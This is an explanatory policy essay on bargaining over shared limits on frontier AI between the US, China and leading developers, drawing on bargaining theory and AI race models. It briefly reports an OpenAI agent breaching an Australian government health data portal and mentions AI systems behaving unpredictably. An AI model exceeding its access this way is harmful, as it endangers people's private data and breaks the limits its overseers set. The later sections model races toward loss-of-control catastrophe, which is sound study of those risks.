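# Bargaining over who gains and who pays when states and firms limit advanced AI together

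## What is being negotiated, and the terms needed to follow it

Distributional bargaining is negotiation over who receives the gains of an agreement and who bears its costs, as distinct from negotiation over whether to agree at all. In trade and climate talks, governments that all want a deal can spend years negotiating who cuts what. A similar dispute has developed over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Several proposals would make these companies hold back together under a shared limit, a rule that binds several developers at once. Every shared limit leaves some developers and countries better placed than others, so parties that all prefer a limit to an open race may still fail to agree on one.

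By October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some form of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to follow, and it was unclear how a slowdown would change the balance between competitors.

### The parties

The main parties are the United States and China, because the leading developers are subject to their laws. A joint limit would give both countries some protection from accidents, such as an autonomous system attacking a hospital or a power grid. But they have different interests in who leads. The US broadcaster VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says China remains close enough to believe it can catch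 up. Freezing the current ranking would end that hope, while the United States would lose its lead under a limit that let Chinese developers draw level. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither step restricts AI development.

The frontier firms in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In China they include large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The American firms have more revenue to lose. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A limit on American firms alone might also send their customers to cheaper rivals. In a test that El Financiero describes, building a website for the same fictional coffee shop cost $48.99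 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

A third group of states hosts chipmaking or data centres. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make chips or the machines that produce them, and several Asian countries rent out computing power. These states earn money from the AI race and can also withhold the chips, machines and computing power it depends on. They are also exposed to restrictions. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described spare capacity in Asian data centres after Washington tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. That was an export rule, not a shared limit, but the same hosts would probably lose some of the same business under a cap on computing.

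States with neither frontier firms nor chips buy AI services from those that have them. A limit could delay their access or make it more expensive, but it could also spare them accidents they had no part in causing. Harm does reach countries without a frontier developer. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. States without frontier firms or chips have little to withhold, so their bargaining position is weak.

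### The kinds of limit

Whoever is ahead, state or firm, is the leader, and whoever trails is the follower. Four kinds of limit are on the table.

- A compute threshold caps the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. It costs most to the party with the most chips, since a developer that could never have reached the cap gives up nothing.
- A timed pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed period. If it stops everybody on the same day it costs the follower most, because the follower must stay behind for as long as the pause lasts.
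- A capability ceiling forbids systems that can do certain things, whatever computing went into them. It costs the leader most, because the leader reaches the ceiling first and then waits while others draw level.
- A condition for release lets developers build a model but not sell it until it has passed some test. It costs most to the firm whose next model is ready for the market.

These are first approximations, and two of them need correcting once followers learn from leaders. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest treatment, examining an American slowdown that China does not match. American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones. The article uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this advantage alone should yield a lead of about 13 months. Each step up in capability takes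 a multiple of the previous step's computing power, so a cut in computing power shortens the lead less than it might seem. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, halving American computing power would shorten it by about three months.

Conditions for release look different too. Chinese labs recover perhaps half of that 13-month lead by distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If American firms delay each release by six months, the labs that train on those outputs also have to wait six months longer, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk concedes that there is little evidence for the size of this effect. The American firms would lose sales, but ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

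### Three obstacles to agreement

Parties may lack a common interest in a deal because at least one of them prefers the race to every deal on offer. They may share an interest but fear cheating, because each could gain by breaking the deal while the others keep it. This is the enforcement problem, and the usual remedies are inspections and penalties. Or they may disagree over shares, with everyone preferring several possible deals to none but ranking those deals differently.

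A small example isolates the disagreement over shares. The numbers are points of benefit per year.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that freezes the ranking | 6 | 3 |
| A ceiling that lets the follower catch up | 3 | 6 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 |

Both sides do better under either deal than with no agreement. But the leader prefers the pause and the follower prefers the ceiling, and if each insists, both end with 1. Game theorists call this Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but differ on which. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the same game to a different subject, developers who must make their AI systems compatible. Once the parties have settled on a deal, neither gains by leaving it. For example, a follower that leaves the pause drops from 3 to 1. The deal therefore needs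 no inspectors, and inspectors could not help the parties choose one. The example leaves out the temptation to cheat. Under real limits on AI, a developer that trains in secret while its rivals comply may gain a lot, so the parties have to both choose a deal and enforce it.

A party's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, here 1 point. Suppose the leader becomes confident of winning the race and values no agreement at 4 points. It will then refuse the ceiling, which gives it only 3, leaving the pause as the only possible deal. If it valued no agreement at 7, it would refuse both deals as they stand, and the parties would no longer have a common interest in either. A party therefore has good reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement.

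A side payment is money, technology or access that one party gives another to get it to accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and it can sometimes save the deal. The follower gets 3 from the pause and needs only a little more than 1, so it can give the leader nearly 2 points, raising the leader's payoff from 6 to almost 8. With the original numbers, the payment would more naturally go from leader to follower, and 1.5 points would turn (6, 3) into (4.5, 4.5). The parties can still disagree about the size of the payment, but adjusting it gives them more possible compromises than a choice between two deals.

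The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a party marks down future gains and losses. At 10 per cent, 6 points next year count for about 5.5 today. Suppose the leader could accept the ceiling now but holds out for a year, hoping the follower will concede the pause. The leader loses 2 points by waiting, because it gets 1 this year instead of 3. If the follower concedes, the leader gains 3 extra points in every later year, which at 10 per cent are worth 30 points today. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the follower giving way is more than one in fifteen. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, the same gains are worth only 6 points today, and the chance must exceed one in three. The follower can reason the same way about holding out for the ceiling, so two patient parties may stay at (1, 1) for a long time.

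The shadow of the future is how much the parties care about their later dealings with each other. A long shadow discourages cheating, because a party that cheats loses years of cooperation. But it also gives each party more reason to hold out for a better share. The tension between these two effects is central to the political scientist James Fearon's model of international bargaining.

All of this assumes that each party cares only about its own score. Rivals may instead care about relative gains, which are measured against each other rather than against their own starting points. Suppose the follower subtracts one point from its score for each point by which the leader outscores it. The pause is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 to the follower, while no agreement is still worth 1, so the follower rejects a deal that would have tripled its benefit.

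### How close the competitors are in late 2026

The two deals in the example differ more when the leader is further ahead. If the competitors are nearly level, the pause, which freezes the ranking, has almost the same effect as the ceiling, which lets the follower catch up, unless one of them expects to overtake the other. When the gap is wide, the follower loses more from the pause and the leader loses more from the ceiling.

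The gap among the leading firms is small and the lead changes often. Within three weeks it went from Anthropic to Google and back. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a composite of nine tests, put Anthropic's best model at 58 points, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 60. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI second.

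A second index can be used to convert such differences roughly into time. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. At that pace, the two-point gap is less than two months of progress.

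This churn may make a deal among firms easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that bargainers have less to fight about when they cannot foresee which arrangement will favour them. A firm with an even chance of being leader or follower next year would value the pause and the ceiling equally, at 4.5 each.

In Epoch AI's comparison, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Later tests found similar gaps. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, are Chinese.

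The estimates outside this band are forecasts or measure something else. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months since January 2026, but this compares models by how they are released, not by country. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months as export controls and defences against distillation take effect. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the published gap because American firms often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing them.

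Chinese and American readers may also see the gap given as a much smaller number. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the two countries' best models were 2.7 per cent apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap of a few per cent in test scores can correspond to a lag of half a year. DeepSeek-V3.2, which appeared in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6 per cent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but two OpenAI models had passed 144.6 in April, more than seven months earlier. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October 2026, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model immediately went from 3 points to 12. For published models, the best-supported figure is a lag of six to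 eight months.

Even an agreed figure would not settle how much the leader can safely concede. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better". A leader that thinks this way will treat any limit that narrows its lead as a loss, even if the limit makes everyone safer.

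### The kinds of evidence

No government has yet signed a binding shared limit on frontier AI, so the evidence on how such a bargain might go is indirect. General bargaining theory shows which obstacles follow from which assumptions, as in the small example above, but not whether those assumptions fit this case. Formal models of an AI race include features that trade talks lack, such as a prize that may go entirely to the winner, but their results depend heavily on numbers the modellers choose. Researchers can replace some of those numbers with estimates of stakes and discount rates, though they can measure firms' revenues far better than a government's patience.

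Past agreements on arms, fisheries, trade and the climate show what real parties accepted and what they received in return. But they are a selective sample, because failed talks leave thinner records, and none dealt with a technology that changes as fast as AI. Experiments can vary one condition at a time, but they use students or members of the public in place of ministers. Surveys show what people say they would support. The dealings among firms and governments between 2024 and 2026 involve the actual parties, but public positions in a negotiation are partly bluff. Draft agreements show which divisions of gains and costs their drafters think workable, but not whether anyone would sign them.

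## What general bargaining theory predicts

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every negotiation between states involves two problems in sequence, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. In the 1980s, political scientists had usually modeled cooperation as one problem or the other, using small games in which each side has two moves. They treated most problems of arms control and trade as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. They treated matters such as technical standards as coordination games like Bach or Stravinsky, where the difficulty is choosing among acceptable outcomes. But negotiators can write a treaty on almost any subject in many ways, and governments rank the versions differently, so they have to settle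 on one before they have anything to enforce.

### The standoff and the enforcement phase

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, one better for each state. The first phase is a war of attrition, in which each state decides how long to hold out for the deal it prefers. Each year without cooperation harms both, and whichever state gives way first accepts the other's deal. In the second phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. Either can gain by cheating until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

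The enforcement phase comes second, but the states look ahead to it while they bargain. Suppose that a deal gives a state z points a year, that undetected cheating would give it g points a year, and that the end of cooperation would cost it c points a year. The discount rate is r, and it takes the other side L years to detect cheating and respond. The state keeps the deal if

r × L ≤ ln[(g + c) / (g − z)]

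With z = 0.5, g = 2 and c = 1, a state with a discount rate of 10 per cent complies if the other side would catch it cheating within about seven years. At 50 per cent, the limit falls to about 17 months. Deals are therefore easier to enforce when states give more weight to future payoffs. If a state gets only 0.1 points from the deal, then at 10 per cent it complies only if detection takes less than about four and a half years, so a lopsided deal needs faster detection than an even one.

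All of this assumes that the injured side can still retaliate when it finds out. Fearon notes that this assumption may fail in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing agreement can eliminate its opponents at once. It would also fail under a shared limit on AI if a secret advance became decisive before the rival noticed it. Patience would then do little to secure compliance.

In the first phase, patience makes agreement harder to reach. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, each side in the earlier example competes for a prize worth 30 points today and loses 2 points for each year of waiting.

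Fearon looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change given the other's. In his equilibrium, each side gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. With these numbers, each side's rate is one in fifteen a year. The combined rate is two in fifteen, so the standoff lasts seven and a half years on average. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, the average is a year and a half. In general, the average wait is the value of the prize divided by the two sides' combined yearly cost of waiting. As the discount rate approaches zero, the value of the prize grows without limit, and so does the average wait.

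Standoffs are shorter when delay does more harm relative to what is in dispute. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent. The states then agree within a year 63 per cent of the time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives 39 per cent. These figures come from the equilibrium in which agreement takes longest. In others, one side may concede at the outset, so a long shadow of the future makes a standoff possible but not certain.

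How long the agreement is expected to last has a similar effect. If the gains from cooperation will end after a fixed time, each year of haggling uses up a larger share of the remaining gains, and the states in the model settle sooner. By this reasoning, governments should find it easier to agree on the terms of a one-year pause than a permanent ceiling.

Fearon supports the model with examples from trade and arms talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the early Cold War, the two superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, yet they kept up an expensive arms race. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up that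 advantage for little in return. Fearon interprets this as holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom he cites, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. If Evangelista is right, the two sides had no common interest in a deal, and the model does not apply. The two readings are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because a government would reject offers in either case.

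Governments' discount rates are hard to measure, so Fearon uses the expected life of an agreement as a stand-in for patience and compares broad categories. He does not claim to have tested the effect of patience itself. Territorial disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would bind the parties for a very long time, often produce long stalemates. Governments tend to quickly settle short-lived matters, such as joint intervention in currency markets. The historical record is also biased, because states that expect cheating do not bargain seriously. A historian who studies serious negotiations will therefore find many disputes over shares and few over cheating, whichever is the greater obstacle overall.

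### What uncertainty about the cost of waiting adds

In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without cooperation, between 1 and 2 points, but not how much its rival loses. The state with the smaller loss holds out longer, and its rival concedes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state losing 1.1 points a year will wait up to 17 years, a state losing 1.5 points will wait up to about four years, and a state losing 2 points will concede at once. Halving the discount rate doubles the waits. Any government can claim that it would manage well without a deal, but waiting makes the claim believable because a government with large losses would not keep waiting.

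An obvious objection to both versions is that governments can compromise. In standard models, fully informed parties who can propose any division agree at once, whatever the discount rate. Fearon replies that a new offer may be hard to make, since leaders need the consent of ministries and interest groups at home. He adds that uncertainty can cause a standoff even when every division is possible, because a party that loses little by holding out may still have to wait to prove it. Theorists have not settled the point. If one side makes all the offers and only the other has private information, the parties can reach agreement immediately when they lose very little from delay, a result economists call the Coase conjecture.

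Uncertainty also explains the early part of a stalemate better than it explains why a stalemate continues after each side has learned the other's strength and resolve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that both sides usually know these things after a few years of civil war, yet many such wars go on. Learning can even make conflict more likely. As the British government became surer during 1939 of what Hitler wanted, it became more certain that it could not accommodate him.

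### The price of impatience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out what happens when the parties can propose any division. Two players share a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and proposes another in the next round, and so on without limit. Each player has a discount factor, the weight it gives to a pie that arrives one round later. The first proposer's is d1 and the other's is d2.

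A proposer need offer no more than the other side would get by refusing. Let x be the first player's share when it proposes, and y the second player's share when it proposes. By refusing, the second player would get y a round later, which is worth d2 × y to it now. The first player therefore offers exactly that amount and keeps x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives

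x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

| First proposer's discount factor | Other player's discount factor | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51 per cent |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 per cent |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 92 per cent |

Equally patient players divide the pie almost evenly, with a small advantage to the one who makes the first offer. In the second row, if a round lasts a year, the players' discount rates are about 11 per cent and 1 per cent, and the impatient player gets a tenth as much as its rival. Exchanging offers more quickly removes the advantage of going first but hardly changes the impatient player's share, because the shares then depend on the ratio of the two discount rates.

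Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player loses a fixed amount every round. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie. If it loses more, even slightly, it gets only the amount the other player loses per round. For example, a first proposer that loses 2 per cent of the pie per round, against a rival that loses 1 per cent, gets 1 per cent. Because small differences can change the result this much, there is reason to trust the direction of the theory's predictions more than their exact size.

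A party that is more afraid of AI accidents loses more in each year without a shared limit. Other things equal, it should therefore expect worse terms than a rival that worries less, even if its fears are justified.

In Rubinstein's model, the second player accepts the first offer, so the model cannot by itself explain talks that last for years. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds a separate game to each round without agreement, with payoffs that depend on what both players do. Rational and fully informed players may then delay agreement if they are patient enough. This fits AI better than Rubinstein's model, since developers keep choosing how fast to move while governments talk. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs during disagreement and not on the discount factor. Unlike in Fearon's model, then, extra patience does not prolong the talks once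 the players are patient enough to delay at all.

The first proposer's advantage can also pass to the second player. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), this happens when both players can publicly commit to a minimum share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With discount factors of 0.95, the first proposer would get about 49 per cent instead of 51, so the order of proposals matters little among patient players in either case. Impatience could also reduce a player's share less in practice than the formula implies. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness also affected the outcome. Players tended to refuse unequal offers, which limits how much a patient party can demand.

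The formula also depends on each party correctly anticipating the other's strategy. DiGiovanni (2026) drops that assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which covers a different case, where AI systems bargain with each other and can make credible commitments in advance. If one system commits to demanding 50 per cent and the other to demanding 70 per cent, no division satisfies both, and each falls back on its outside option. Governments can make a similar mistake by publicly committing to incompatible demands, though they can usually back down with some political damage.

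### Power and the choice among efficient deals

A deal is efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. The pause and the ceiling in the earlier example are both efficient, and so is every side payment that moves points from one party to the other. In 1991, the political scientist Stephen Krasner used the history of global communications to argue that governments had less trouble finding efficient deals than choosing among them, and that the distribution of power determined which one they chose.

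Krasner's cases differ in whether the stronger side needed the weaker. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was one-sided and governments disagreed on basic principles, they created no common rules. With the radio spectrum, no state could get what it wanted alone, because stations that share a frequency interfere with each other. Governments agreed on rules for the spectrum and revised them as the balance of power changed. The comparison suggests that a follower in AI has more influence over the terms of a limit when its accidents could harm the leader. A leader that could protect itself alone would have little reason to negotiate.

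Krasner's explanation becomes circular if the only sign of a state's power is that it got its way. Fearon defines the more powerful state on a given issue as the one that loses less if there is no agreement, which an observer could estimate beforehand. By this measure, a large country can be weak on an issue where it badly needs a deal. In the version of Fearon's model with uncertainty, the state that loses less without an agreement holds out longer and gets its preferred terms, as Krasner would expect.

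A powerful state can also get the deal it prefers without a standoff. If it loses little without an agreement, it will not keep one that treats it badly, so its preferred deal may be the only enforceable one. The weaker state then concedes at once, because no other deal could be enforced. Krasner asked whether coordination or cheating was the more common obstacle. In Fearon's account, the two cannot be ranked separately if the prospect of cheating determines which deals are possible.

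### When relative gains block a deal

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit a rival more. His claim set off a long debate about whether states pursue relative or absolute gains. In Fearon's account, relative gains can block a deal only if the party that gains more cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to extract concessions later, and the parties cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them.

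Duncan Snidal emphasized the second condition in 1991, pointing out that those who stressed relative gains had not explained why the parties could not adjust the division. In the earlier example, the follower subtracted the leader's advantage from its own score and so rejected the pause. Suppose the leader pays the follower a third of a point a year. The scores become 5.67 for the leader and 3.33 for the follower, the gap shrinks to 2.33, and the follower values the deal at 1, the same as no agreement. A slightly larger payment makes it prefer the deal, and the leader still keeps most of its gain. Adjustment fails only in the extreme case where both parties care only about the gap, because any change that improves the gap for one then worsens it for the other.

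Grieco replied that states do receive unequal gains in practice, and that it was implausible that they routinely solve this problem by bargaining. But if they fail because they cannot agree on a division, the obstacle is partly a dispute over shares. Fearon sees one other way the second condition could hold. Parties that dislike risk and cannot predict how the gains will be distributed may prefer the status quo to every division on offer. That possibility is hard to dismiss for AI, because it is so uncertain how a limit would affect the leader's advantage.

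Trade disputes are weaker evidence that states worry about relative gains than the debate might suggest. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff barriers, and Michael Mastanduno studied American trade disputes with Japan. Both found hard bargaining for advantage. Fearon objects that the governments seem to have worried about their own industries' long-run growth, which is an absolute gain, and that there is little sign they feared military threats or economic extortion. A fear of military threats is more plausible for frontier AI, because a large lead might have military uses. Powell had already published a formal analysis of this kind of setting in 1991, in which today's gains change tomorrow's bargaining power. Seen this way, the relative-gains problem is a type of commitment problem.

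### Commitment problems when power shifts

Fighting destroys part of what states are fighting over, so some division should always leave both sides better off than a war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why states may still fail to agree on one: they may hide information from each other, be unable to divide what they want, or be unable to keep their promises.

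Powell reduces the list to two. If two states want a territory that they cannot divide, they could draw lots for it with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. This can fail because the loser may refuse to honour the draw. The argument also applies to a winner-take-all AI race. The indivisible prize does not by itself rule out a deal, but somebody has to hold the loser to the result.

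Promises are hardest to believe when power is shifting. Suppose a rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Suppose also that both states are patient enough that a single year matters little to them. The declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize if it fights now.

- If the rising state's chance of winning is about to reach 0.5, it will soon be able to demand 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The declining state would keep 0.60, which is more than it gets from war, so it waits.
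- If the chance is about to reach 0.6, the demand will be 0.48 and the declining state would keep only 0.52. It fights now, although war wastes a fifth of the prize.

In the second case, the rising state would promise to ask for less later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would prefer such a guarantee to war but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Powell's general condition is that bargaining can fail when power shifts more in a single period than the parties would save by not fighting. In this example, with a fifth of the prize at risk, the threshold is a rise of 0.25 in the chance of winning.

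That condition also applies outside war. Powell applies it to coups and to officials who insulate a policy from their successors, both inefficient ways to lock in a share while one still can. Similarly, an AI leader that expects a capability ceiling to let the follower catch up may prefer to race while it is ahead, because the follower could later demand better terms. If so, the pace of the shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same shift were spread over ten years, the declining party could concede a little each year, and no single year's loss would justify conflict.

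Concessions can also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Losing either territory would have weakened the side that gave it up and invited further demands. Some side payments in an AI deal would create the same problem. A leader that gave the follower chips or access to its models would strengthen the party it fears. Ordinary trade concessions would do so less directly.

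The analogy to Powell's model is limited because, in the model, using power settles the division for good. Racing ahead would do that only if the winner's lead lasted. A leader that expects to lose its advantage anyway gains much less by refusing a deal.

### Why treaties with many members often achieve little

The bargaining described so far has had two parties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would join and keep a treaty that no outside body can enforce. He concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) contains a version of this problem simple enough to work by hand.

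Suppose five identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. A country that cuts loses 4 points, and every country, whether it cuts or not, receives 3 points for each country that does. If all five cut, each gets 15 − 4 = 11 points. But a treaty to cut pollution would have only two members. Each member gets 6 − 4 = 2 points, while each of the three outsiders gets 6. An outsider that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than 6, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cutting as well and both would get nothing.

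Now suppose that there are 150 countries, that each loses 149 points by making a cut, and that every cut gives every country 1 point. All 150 join. If one left, the other 149 would each get 149 − 149 = 0 by carrying on, no better than abandoning the treaty, so their threat to abandon it is believable. But the threat works only because the treaty is worth so little, just 1 point to each country when all 150 cooperate. In the first example, the remaining members would still gain a great deal by carrying on after one had left, so nobody believes that they would stop.

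Scholars have long disputed why states mostly comply with treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes credited a norm of keeping agreements. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered that states comply because they sign agreements that require little of them. Barrett shows that the norm would not be enough, because countries would still be free not to sign. Even if every signatory always kept its word, membership in the first example would stop at two. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, but FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, asked whether the conventions might merely codify what states would have done anyway.

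Two countries, by contrast, can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model. If either leaves, the other is better off stopping too, so each knows that leaving would end the arrangement. This is the best theoretical reason to expect more from a deal between the United States and China than from a worldwide treaty. The advantage holds only if no third party matters. Barrett warns that even three countries may be too many, and in the example with a cost of 4 the third stays out. A two-party limit on AI would face the same problem if a developer elsewhere approached the frontier.

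Barrett's model also leaves out much of the bargaining, because its countries are identical and choose only whether to cooperate, so they have no terms to dispute. A leader and a follower do have terms to dispute, and they may not agree on a deal even if they could sustain one. The model also covers only benefits that reach everyone. A treaty can attract many more members when existing members can reward those who join or restrict trade with those who do not, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

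Having more parties in the talks may even shorten a standoff. Fearon observes that a state that holds out in such talks risks being left out of a deal among the others, and this risk pushes it to settle sooner, much as impatience would. When Britain slowed the negotiations on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. A single firm or a smaller state could face such pressure over AI, but the United States and China would not, because neither could make an effective limit without the other.

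## What models of an AI race or pause predict

Models of an AI race combine a winner-take-all prize with a danger to everyone, whoever causes it. Early models describe a race without any agreement. Newer ones cover when rivals would pause and how long a pause could last.

### Closeness, hostility and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's hostility toward rivals, so at a hostility of 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

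If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, overtaking is no longer worth the extra risk to the follower. The chance of disaster is therefore highest when rivals are hostile and close in capability. With a hostility of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it is 80 per cent. Raising the lead to 0.6 lowers it to 40 per cent, while halving the hostility instead lowers it to 60 per cent.

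Information can add to the danger. For two teams whose capabilities vary as widely as their safety levels can, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In their model, states that get information about their rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Inspections under a shared limit would produce such information, so if the limit later collapsed, they could make a race between near equals more dangerous.

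Neither model includes an agreement, but the older one includes hostility, which measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. A winner that shared its gains would reduce that loss and make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology and merging projects for this reason. The winner would have to keep its promise to share after it had won, which is a commitment problem of the kind Powell described.

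*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the harsher prediction that each of two rival states will cut safety to the minimum. In its model, a state's score is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone loses ground. The score does not include safety, so the prediction follows almost directly from that assumption. If the multiple is below 1, an equal slowdown lowers both scores, and the two states have no common interest in a limit.

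### When the leader would pause and the follower would not

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Their model allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning the race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

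In one model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. The choice depends on four variables.

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage. It sets the odds of winning when both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse the loser fares after a safe victory. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
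- The cost of losing control is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, about whether and how superintelligence can be built, makes a given lead less decisive.

Different values produce four strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

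Subversion arises because the two states get different things from restraint. The leader will probably win anyway, so racing gains it little and adds the risk of catastrophe. The follower will probably lose if both hold back, and the leader's restraint gives it an opening. It joins a pause only if the cost of losing control is at least

W / (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, s is the 85 per cent chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty. With a winner-take-all prize, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a leader who would win 73 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1.57. The leader pauses whatever the follower does once the cost exceeds 0.70, and pauses alone when the cost is between 0.70 and 1.57.

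If losing control is exactly as bad as a safe victory is good, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.47 | 0.08 |

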